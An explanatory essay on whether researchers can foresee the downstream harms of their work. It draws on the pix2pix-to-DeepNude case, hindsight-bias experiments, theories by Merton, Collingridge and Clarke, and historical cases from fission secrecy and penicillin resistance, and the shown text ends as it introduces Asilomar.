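# Whether Researchers Can Foresee the Harms Their Research Leads To

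## What it means to foresee a harm

Downstream harm is damage that occurs after research leaves the lab, through the use, misuse, failure or wide adoption of something the research made possible. Misuse means that someone other than the researchers deliberately uses their results to do harm. Funders, conferences and governments increasingly ask researchers to describe downstream harm in advance, in the hope that the people who know a technique best can also predict where it will lead. Much of this demand is in biology and artificial intelligence (AI), where a published method can spread quickly and be used for purposes its inventors never had in mind. Evidence of how well researchers can predict harm depends on what counts as a correct prediction.

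In November 2016 four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published pix2pix, a method that learns from pairs of images how to turn one kind of picture into another, such as an aerial photograph into a map, a sketch into a photo, or a daytime scene into the same scene at night. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) presented it as a "general-purpose solution". The paper's last revision, in November 2018, describes what members of the public had made with pix2pix, all of it creative, and does not mention misuse. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer who went by Alberto released DeepNude, an application that took a photograph of a clothed woman and produced a realistic picture of her naked. He said in Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click* that he had based it on pix2pix.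 He got the idea when he learned that such networks could turn day into night, and reasoned that they could also turn a picture of a clothed person into a naked one.

The step looks obvious now, but it is harder to tell whether it looked obvious in 2016. The paper does not mention it, which is weak evidence either way because the big machine learning conferences did not yet expect authors to write about misuse.

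### Four questions in one

"Could they have foreseen it?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four:

- What kind of harm will occur, and to whom?
- By what path will it come about, that is, who will do what with which part of the research?
- How likely is it, and on what scale?
- When will it happen?

People can foresee the kind of harm but be wrong about whom it will hurt. In May 2018, thirteen months before DeepNude, Colyer (2018) called the new image methods "troubling" in *Image-to-image translation with conditional adversarial networks*, a blog post about the Berkeley paper. Colyer feared a "post-reality" society in which anyone could cheaply fake audio, pictures and video to tell any story. Colyer was right about the fakery but expected the victims to be a public that no longer knew what to believe, whereas DeepNude's victims were the women in the pictures. Motherboard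 pointed out that, since late 2017, politicians and the press had also treated deepfakes (AI-made videos that put one person's face on another's body) mainly as a disinformation problem, although people had most often used them against women.

Even the kind of harm can be defined broadly or narrowly. The prediction "People will make fake images" covers DeepNude, but it is so broad that it is almost impossible to get wrong and nearly useless. A legislator or a website could have used a narrower prediction, such as "People will make nude pictures of women who never posed for any," to prepare.

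The research led to harm through Alberto, a hobbyist who had begun studying AI about two years earlier. He remembered advertisements for X-ray glasses from old magazines, wanted money after some failed start-ups, and trained his system on more than 10,000 nude photographs. Nobody could have predicted Alberto in particular, but a forecaster might have predicted someone like him, given free code and the large supply of nude pictures of women online. Alberto said that supply was the reason the application worked only on women.

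Alberto, who created DeepNude, knew the most about the harm it could do and how that harm would come about, but he still misjudged its scale. He said he had asked himself whether the app could hurt someone. He reasoned that Photoshop could already produce the same results and that somebody else would build the same thing within a year. The free version covered its output with a large watermark, but the $50 version carried only a "FAKE" stamp, which a buyer could crop out. Within days he took the app down. The makers said they had "greatly underestimated" the demand, according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). Poynter (2019) reported that copies of the code had by then spread across the internet.

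DeepNude appeared two years and seven months after the Berkeley paper. Colyer gave no date, and warnings of this type rarely include one. A warning that a harm will happen "some day" doesn't help anyone decide whether a law or a detection tool needs to be ready by 2019 or by 2040.

### Unintended and unanticipated

Cases like pix2pix are usually called "unintended consequences", a phrase that leaves unclear whether anyone expected them. An unanticipated consequence is one that nobody involved expected, while an unintended consequence is one that nobody was aiming at, though they may have expected it. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects, but knows about them and accepts them. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about unanticipated consequences and their causes, but later writers replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended" as if the two words meant the same.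 *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) explains that all unanticipated consequences are unintended, but unintended consequences can be anticipated or unanticipated.

By his own account, Alberto did not intend the harm to women, but he had clearly anticipated it. The Berkeley researchers did not intend it either, and their paper does not show whether they anticipated it.

In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue that some people benefit from using the phrase "unintended consequences" loosely. They describe a conversation in which an enthusiast for "smart cities" proposes a central traffic system that could clear the road for ambulances. A colleague raises mass surveillance, the risk that one hack could disable a whole city, the environmental cost of all the sensors, and the long wait the patient will face at the hospital anyway. "Sure," he answers. "There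 are always unintended consequences." That ends the discussion. He has just heard the consequences listed, so they are no longer unanticipated, but the phrase lets him treat them as bad luck. Parvin and Pollock also describe a related "angel trick", in which the designer claims to answer only for a small domain and leaves everything outside it for ethicists or policymakers to handle later.

Parvin and Pollock's evidence is one scene, which they composed from several of their own encounters, so it shows that the excuse exists but not how common it is. The enthusiast also has a point, since a traffic engineer does not run the hospitals. Parvin and Pollock would reply that somebody knowingly decided to leave the waiting room out of the plan. That seems right when the warning came first, as it did in their scene, but it is much less clear when critics call a harm foreseeable only after it has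 happened.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a harm that someone predicted and that occurred. A miss is a harm that occurred but that no one predicted. A false alarm is a predicted harm that did not occur. Leaving out any of these makes it easy to overstate how well someone foresaw harms.

Suppose a line of research leads to five harms. One researcher had warned of fifty harms, including all five that occurred. A colleague had warned of three, two of which occurred. The first researcher foresaw more of the harms (5 out of 5, against 2 out of 5), but anyone who acted on all fifty warnings would have wasted nine-tenths of the effort. The colleague's warnings came true more often (2 in 3, against 1 in 10), even though the colleague missed three of the five harms. Whether missed harms or false alarms matter more depends on how much damage a missed harm does and how burdensome a needless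 precaution is.

Weather forecasters can also count the dry days on which they correctly forecast no rain. There is no sensible way to give researchers similar credit for not predicting harms that never happened, because the number of such harms is unlimited.

False alarms are harder to collect than hits or misses. Histories of technology tend to start from a disaster and work backwards to see who warned of it, so they can find only hits and misses. DeepNude has the same limitation as an example, because it involves a harm that happened. When a prediction looks like a false alarm, the harm may still happen later, which is another reason for predictions to include a date, or people may have heeded the warning and prevented it. Only a record of what people did after the warning can show whether they prevented the harm or the prediction was wrong.

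A fair test therefore needs predictions written down before the event, rather than recalled afterwards, and specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable once it has happened. The founding experiments date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that work, describes giving students in Israel 150-word accounts of obscure events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible endings. Some students read only the account, while others read a version with a final sentence saying which ending had happened. Different groups were given different endings, so most of these students had false information. All the students then estimated, from the text, how probable each ending had been.

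Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding estimates were 21% and 38%. Across four events and 24 such comparisons, students who had been told an outcome always gave it a higher chance, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds.

The ending students read also changed which facts they thought mattered. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory thought it highly relevant, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought it had little relevance. Similarly, the day-to-night pictures in the Berkeley paper appeared alongside half a dozen other examples, and looked like a clue only after DeepNude.

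Knowing the ending raised students' estimates even when the task required them to disregard it. Fischhoff told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 guessed how students who had not been told the ending had answered, and those in this group who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

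People also misremember their own forecasts. In another study Fischhoff reports, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A good many of the events they had originally called nearly impossible did occur, but almost none of the events they remembered calling nearly impossible did. Having forgotten these surprises, they had less reason to distrust their next forecast.

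The size of hindsight bias is less certain than textbooks suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. One succeeded, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a small effect of 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. Short accounts of unfamiliar wars may not produce the bias reliably. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites a wide range of other settings in which researchers have found it, and adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

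Some of the most relevant evidence comes from law, where courts must decide what a defendant should have foreseen. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. Some heard a planning committee consider whether to pay a bridge operator through the winter as a precaution against flooding. Others heard matching testimony in a trial, after the city had declined to pay and a flood had wrecked a bakery. Three-quarters of the planning group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but a majority of the trial group called the city's decision negligent. In a third version, the judge told participants to beware of hindsight and imagine other outcomes, which made no significant difference. Hindsight also affects judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes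 an experiment in which judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

The feeling that the Berkeley researchers should have foreseen DeepNude is therefore very weak evidence. Colyer's post is better evidence because its date shows that it was written before DeepNude appeared. An informed reader considered the dangers of the same paper and named a different danger. This was one person's passing remark, and others may have predicted better, but their predictions would also need dates to count as evidence.

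### Where researchers now have to predict

Grant applications are among the older places where researchers have had to consider the effects of their work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) notes that the US National Science Foundation, UK Research and Innovation and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme all required applicants to address the impact of their work. These requirements were mostly worded in terms of public benefit, which gave applicants no reason to dwell on harm. One British funder asked nanoscience applicants for a register of risks, but most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. University ethics boards, which review research on human subjects, look mainly at the effects on participants and much less at the later effects of the research.

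In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require that each paper include an impact statement on the possible social effects of the work, good and bad. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors have finished the research by the time they submit a paper, whereas a funder can still change a project. NeurIPS has since moved to a checklist. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, applications or data, but does not ask them to estimate how likely a harm is or when it might occur. ICML's *Research Ethics* exempts authors from dealing comprehensively with risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". Pix2pix was a general-purpose method, and in 2016 its authors could have called an undressing application speculative.

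Biology has gone further, with rules for dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but could also be used to do harm. In July 2026 the US government released a policy that bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The earlier rules were based on a limited list of regulated pathogens. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the new ones are based on the potential consequences of the work. Applying them therefore requires a forecast, not just checking a list. Scientists do not always make that forecast alone, since NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes independent, "top-down" assessments for some projects.

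Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models face the same demand on a larger scale. Many have published safety frameworks, which are their own rules for how they will test models for severe risks and what they will do if a model reaches a set danger level. The company that wants to release a model is usually also the one that judges whether it is safe enough to release.

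## Theoretical arguments about how much can be foreseen

Impact statements, dual-use reviews and safety frameworks are worth writing only if someone can foresee harms far enough ahead. Several theorists have doubted that anyone can, for reasons that apply even to honest researchers who try hard. Their critics reply that these reasons are much stronger for some technologies than for others.

### Merton's five causes

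Robert Merton's 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate what their actions lead to. Merton wrote about social action in general, but there are examples of each in research.

The plainest obstacle to foresight is ignorance. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons for decades before the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered, in the 1970s, that chlorine from these compounds destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts this among the hardest environmental problems of the past half century, because nobody had known that the mechanism of harm existed. Merton added that some ignorance is reasonable, since people need time for things other than prediction.

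People also make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Developers first built general-purpose sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative, to assess product reviews. Others later used them to predict suicidal intent (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*).

Merton called another cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow. For example, a team trying to predict which links people will click can measure its success every hour, while treating what those people end up reading as someone else's responsibility.

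Basic values have a similar effect. A scientist who believes science should be open may release code without asking who will download it. Merton's last cause is the self-defeating prediction, a forecast that changes behaviour once it is public and so fails to come true. He thought Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which slowed the trend.

Only ignorance limits what anyone could have foreseen. Researchers who miss a consequence because they are focused on an immediate interest or a strong principle could often have seen it if they had looked. A conference that requires an impact statement makes them look, but the requirement can't help them foresee harms that depend on chemistry nobody has discovered.

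### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, it is easy to change but its effects are still unknown. By the time the harmful consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

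The dilemma has two causes. A technology's effects become visible only when people build products from it, use them in large numbers and adjust their lives around them. The same process creates firms, workers and customers who want the technology to stay, as well as other technologies that depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. For example, scientists did not explain how exhaust fumes form smog over Los Angeles until the 1950s, when doing without cars was no longer an option.

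Software can spread so quickly that there is little time when it is easy to control. The philosopher Seth Lazar notes in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) that by 2010 a new technique for predicting clicks could go from a conference talk to 700 million Facebook users within months. When code is published, the period of easy control may end that day. The withdrawal of the app DeepNude, for instance, came too late to stop it from spreading.

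Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he wanted societies to choose technologies that make it easy to recover from mistakes. Such technologies have low fixed costs, let people discover mistakes quickly and leave alternatives available. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision the "control cost". By that measure, a model that a company runs on its own servers is a safer choice than one it gives away, whatever anyone predicts about either, because the company can still change or withdraw it. Anticipatory governance, which prepares for several possible futures at once, takes a similar practical approach.

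Genus and Stirling complain that scholars who cite the dilemma usually ignore this remedy. They also point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide in advance who counts as affected by a technology, and that his preference for small, reversible steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change that seem to need large, rapid ones.

### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted bad predictions by experts into two groups. He called one group failures of nerve, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to "an inescapable conclusion". For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

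A failure of imagination occurs when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Within decades, scientists proved him wrong using the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off. Clarke considered this kind of failure "less blameworthy" because no one could have imagined the instrument.

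Clarke later used the phrase more loosely. In an article from about 1970, he describes the chief engineer of the British post office, who was asked whether the telephone had any use in England and replied that the country had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer knew all he needed to about what a telephone did, but he could picture it only as a substitute for something he already had. People in Clarke's other examples made the same mistake, judging inventions by conditions that the inventions were about to change. Critics of the first cars pointed out that there were no roads outside the cities, and in a story Clarke admits may be apocryphal, a committee turned down Gutenberg's press because hardly anybody could read.

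The difference matters when people apply the phrase to researchers, as Boyarskaya and her colleagues did in 2020 with the impact statements in machine learning papers. Comte's mistake is much more excusable than the post office engineer's. DeepNude resembles the telephone case, because by 2016 the method, the photographs and the demand for fake nudes all existed and somebody only had to combine them.

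Clarke's collection can't show how often experts fail, because he went looking for failures. His own forecasts in the 1970 article are a fairer sample. He expected homes "within ten years" to have a screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging information with anyone. He also expected readers to call up any newspaper in the world at the touch of a button. But he thought the city was doomed and that specially bred chimpanzees might do the housework. His best predictions got the kind of change right and the date wrong by a couple of decades. They were mostly about benefits, and he said little about who might be hurt.

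### Methods that can do almost anything

The list of ways a general-purpose method could cause harm has no obvious end, unlike the list for a ladder, and its developers may not even know what the method can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument about language models. A model's training loss, roughly its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Developers can therefore forecast a large model's loss from small ones. But individual skills improve much less regularly, so a company could know that its next model would be better without knowing which skills would improve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than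 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If its accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90%, its score on whole answers jumps to 66% (0.9⁴). Someone tracking the accuracy per digit would see gradual improvement and could have foreseen the rise. OpenAI reported the same year that it had closely predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It said that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

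Smoother curves help researchers predict only the changes that come from making the same kind of model bigger. Lazar describes a surprise that came from a change in training. Language models used to spend equal effort on every word and could not easily recover from a bad start, so a sceptic could reasonably argue that their abilities had a ceiling. Then developers used reinforcement learning to teach models to work through hard problems at length before answering, which reduced both obstacles. Nobody could have predicted this from a graph of training loss. Even an accurate forecast of a model's abilities would not establish how people will use them, and most downstream harm begins with that use.

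### Guessing the whole path

Even modest uncertainty builds up when a harm depends on several things happening in turn. Imagine a laboratory that publishes a method for copying a person's voice. A forecaster predicts the following:

1. Another group makes the method work from a few seconds of speech.
2. A company turns it into a cheap app.
3. Criminals take it up before anyone has a reliable way to detect it.
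4. They telephone elderly people in the voices of their grandchildren.
5. The victims send money by bank transfer.

Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of correctly guessing each step on the path from research to harm, and the guesses are independent. The chance of getting every step right is about 33% for a path of five steps (0.8⁵) and 11% for a path of ten. To have an even chance of getting all five steps right, the forecaster would need to be right about each one 87% of the time.

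"People will use copied voices to deceive" is a far safer prediction, because many routes lead to it. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Colyer's warning about the Berkeley paper fits this pattern, because it was easy to name fakery as a harm but not to name its victims.

Real guesses are seldom independent. Somebody who knows how fraud gangs operate will tend to get steps 3 to 5 all right or all wrong, which raises the chance of getting every step right, although never above 0.8. A precaution may also be useful without anybody foreseeing the whole path. A bank that delays large payments to new recipients blocks this fraud and several others, even if nobody foresaw that grandchildren would be involved.

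### Is the dilemma as bad as it sounds?

*Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that the tension Collingridge described is real but argues that experience has refuted its most extreme form. A new technology may not cause a new kind of harm, because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Engineers can often work out what a novel factory will burn, emit and leave behind, and they already know what those substances do. Regulators usually act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but not because they do not understand how the harm occurs.

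Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, provides a different reply, which is that strong control can make up for some weakness in foresight. Nobody can fully analyse every way a reactor might fail, but operators manage the danger with layers of redundant protection at a small number of closely watched sites, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. The article puts the toll from Chernobyl, by far the worst accident, at roughly 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 from cancer, against an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. It concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are rare.

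Neither reply is very reassuring about AI, which the article counts among the hard cases. It describes AI as a set of diverse capabilities under one name, whose harms depend heavily on what people choose to do with them. But its reasoning implies that some AI harms should be easier to foresee or control than others. DeepNude made an old harm easier to inflict, and a harm of that sort should be easier to anticipate than one with no precedent. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also monitor its use and intervene, much as a reactor operator can, while researchers who publish their code give up that power.

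Liebert and Schmidt criticise the dilemma on different grounds in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). They read Collingridge as assuming that society stands outside research and waits for its effects. They argue that practical purposes now shape even basic science, so an assessor can examine researchers' aims at the very start, before there are consequences to study. This works well when the declared aim is a specific use, such as recognising faces in crowds. It would have revealed little about the possible harms of pix2pix, whose declared aim was to turn one kind of picture into another.

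### Foresight within a horizon

Lazar defends foresight but first concedes that some confident forecasts were wrong, including predictions that the internet would inevitably seal everyone into echo chambers and that AI-made content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. He thinks these forecasters tried to predict the future from the technology alone and ignored the society that would use it.

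Lazar proposes to stay within a "technological horizon", by which he means the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and present institutions. An analyst who does this considers plausible extensions of existing systems, assumes roughly the existing economy and legal order, and asks which features of those systems would make particular harms more likely. Lazar's example is AI agents that carry out complex tasks for their users. He expects such agents to concentrate power further, because a few large platform companies already dominate the digital economy. He presents this as one pressure among many that designers and regulators could resist, and he does not forecast the overall outcome.

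The restriction makes predictions hard to disprove. If someone claims that agents will *tend* to concentrate power and power disperses instead, they can always attribute the dispersal to other forces. Of the four questions about a harm (what kind, by what path, how likely and when), Lazar's method helps with the kind and part of the path. That may be enough for someone designing a product, but not for someone who must decide how much to spend on a precaution, or by what date.

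It is also hard to say how far ahead researchers can foresee. Lazar suspects that they can foresee even AI capable of transforming every sector of society, because such systems will probably resemble today's at least as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, resembles OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. But this comparison weakens his case, because a similar design evidently does not guarantee foreseeable abilities. GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and few people who studied it in 2019 would have predicted what R1 could do. Lazar himself recalls that in mid-2022 many observers still thought real command of language would require human-level general intelligence.

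### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Lazar offers one success as evidence that foresight works. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against disadvantaged groups. He argues that these warnings have kept the harm so far smaller than their readers might reasonably have feared. His examples are a racist labelling error in Google's photo software, offensive search results for "black girls", and face recognition that was less accurate for some groups than for others.

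All three are weak examples of prediction, because people found the faults in products already in use. Lazar half-admits this when he writes that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early". They are better examples of warnings that worked, and in the case of face recognition there is something close to a test of whether the warning made a difference. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for three companies' systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and found that all three did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit and reported in 2019 that the three companies had cut their error rates for those women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, about as many as the other three companies had in the original audit.

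That is good evidence that public criticism changed products. Lazar's larger claim, that it reduced the total harm, is plausible but unproven. Error rates on test photographs don't measure wrongful arrests or refused loans, and no one wrote down beforehand how much discrimination to expect, so there is no baseline for judging whether the harm was "less than one might have feared".

The same difficulty arises with any warning that people act on. Suppose an analyst warns that a new benefits system will wrongly reject 1,000 people in its first year. The agency corrects the fault, and the system wrongly rejects 50. Anyone who compares the forecast with the outcome will conclude that the analyst exaggerated twentyfold, although the warning may have spared 950 people. This is Merton's self-defeating prediction, and it makes the most useful warnings look like false alarms. It also lets forecasters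 who were wrong claim that their warnings prevented the harm. Besides a record of the response, the best way to tell a useful warning from a wrong one is a comparison with a place where nobody responded, as Amazon and Kairos happened to provide. Forecasters can help by stating the condition, in this case that the system will wrongly reject 1,000 people if the agency changes nothing.

Predictions can also help to make themselves come true. In Collingridge's "hedging circle", as Genus and Stirling recount it, planners expected demand for electricity to grow and built power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew. The forecast would count as correct, although the planners had helped to cause the growth they predicted.

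### Nordmann's "if and then"

In his 2007 article *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized writing on the ethics of nanotechnology for habitually moving from a remote possibility to a demand for attention now. A writer might argue, for example, that if implants could one day link brains directly to computers, then society must decide who should have them. The "if" is then forgotten, and readers debate an imagined future as though it had arrived. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and thought such debates drew it away from developments already under way.

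If the implants have a 5% chance of ever working, and working implants would have an 80% chance of causing serious inequality, the overall chance of that inequality is 4%. Someone who treats the implants as certain to work would put it at 80%, which is twenty times too high.

Lazar replies that a projection that keeps its condition explicit does not claim the technology is coming, so it cannot plausibly feed hype. This answers the logical point better than the practical one, because Nordmann's complaint was that writers and readers lose sight of the condition. They would be less likely to overlook a stated probability. Lazar is more convincing when he argues that future harms may be graver than present ones and that refusing to consider them is irrational. A 4% chance of a very large harm can deserve more attention than a small harm that is certain, provided that people keep the low probability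 in mind.

Lazar says that only evidence could settle whether attention to the future takes attention away from the present, and he offers none. The trade-off is easiest to believe on a small scale. For example, an author who has one paragraph for social impact and fills it with superintelligence leaves out the people whose photographs are in the dataset. Nordmann did not want researchers to stop thinking ahead. In later work that Genus and Stirling cite, he favoured searching for alternative scenarios and technical options over trying to know the future comprehensively.

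## Historical cases from physics and biology

Scientists' past predictions are one way to test these arguments. Physics and biology have some of the best-documented cases because scientists in both fields discussed possible harms in lectures, telegrams and official reports before they knew the outcome.

### Rutherford and Szilárd

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke in Leicester about a quarter-century of work on turning one element into another. According to Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned people who hoped to get power from such changes that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". At the time, experimenters put far more energy into bombarding atoms than they got out. The report called the neutron, discovered the year before, a powerful tool for research, but nobody yet knew that it could split a heavy nucleus.

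Rutherford therefore lacked the vital fact, so his failure was of the kind Clarke considers more excusable. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens give a fuller version of the remark in *Nuclear Fission*, in which Rutherford was speaking only of the means and knowledge available in 1933. He described those soundly, but many people took the remark as a forecast.

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began working on the opposite possibility the same year. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings the number would pass 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilárd patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed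 that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected most people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

Leading British physicists thought Szilárd's chain reaction was unworkable, and Weart notes that they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. Szilárd had foreseen the kind of harm but not how it would come about, because he didn't know which element would sustain the reaction. An official who read his patent in 1935 would have had little reason to act on it.

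### The attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938, researchers supplied the missing step by discovering that neutrons could split uranium. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep further work secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. He thought a split nucleus would probably release too few neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilárd later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought "the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen".

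On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published their discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilárd had found the same thing but asked their journal to hold the papers back.

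At the end of March, Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promptly supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr also went along with it, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

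Joliot refused because his team believed in open science and feared that rivals would publish first and leave them without money to develop nuclear power. They also believed a mistaken news report that the Americans had already announced the main result. On 22 April Nature published their estimate that each split nucleus releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries.

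Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi's team had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and relied on a rare form of hydrogen, which was always in short supply. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. By that summer a committee of physicists was vetting all American papers on fission, with no government involvement.

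Szilárd's foresight did not come from expertise alone, since Fermi, Bohr and Joliot knew at least as much physics. Bohr and the French physicists expected no bomb for many years, if ever. They were right about the bomb they pictured, which needed tons of natural uranium, but nobody had yet seriously considered the two materials that would make a practical weapon.

Two lesser-known episodes are more informative about ordinary researchers. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission. A few weeks earlier Louis Turner at Princeton had worked out on paper what that step would lead to. According to Weart, Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilárd did realise it, and persuaded Turner to delay publication. But Szilárd had been thinking about little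 else for more than five years, and few researchers can give that much attention to the possible misuse of their work.

### Fleming and antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that its misuse could make bacteria resistant. In the lecture, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), he imagined a time when anyone could buy the drug in a shop. In his example, a Mr X takes some for a sore throat, but not enough to kill the bacteria, and the survivors become resistant. He infects his wife, who develops pneumonia and dies because penicillin doesn't work against it.

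This prediction is unusually specific about the kind of harm, how it would happen and who would suffer it, though it gives no date or scale. It was also easier to make than it seems, because Fleming was extending a known effect to a world in which many more people took the drug. He told the audience that scientists could easily make bacteria resistant in the laboratory, and that the same thing had "occasionally happened in the body". ReAct, a network that works on antibiotic resistance, dates the first observed case to 1947, two years after the lecture.

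Britain restricted penicillin to prescription in 1947, so people couldn't simply buy it in a shop. Resistance spread anyway, including in hospitals, where doctors chose the dose. Fleming's advice, "If you use penicillin, use enough", doesn't address patients taking a full course they don't need or farmers giving antibiotics to healthy animals.

Bill Frankland, a former student of Fleming's, recalled hearing him warn in 1936 that doctors would overuse penicillin. Frankland was 106 when Imperial College London published the interview, some eight decades after the lecture and long after resistance had become well known. Hindsight bias could have shaped his memory, so the printed text of 1945 is much better evidence.

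### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975 researchers, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide whether and how the work should resume.

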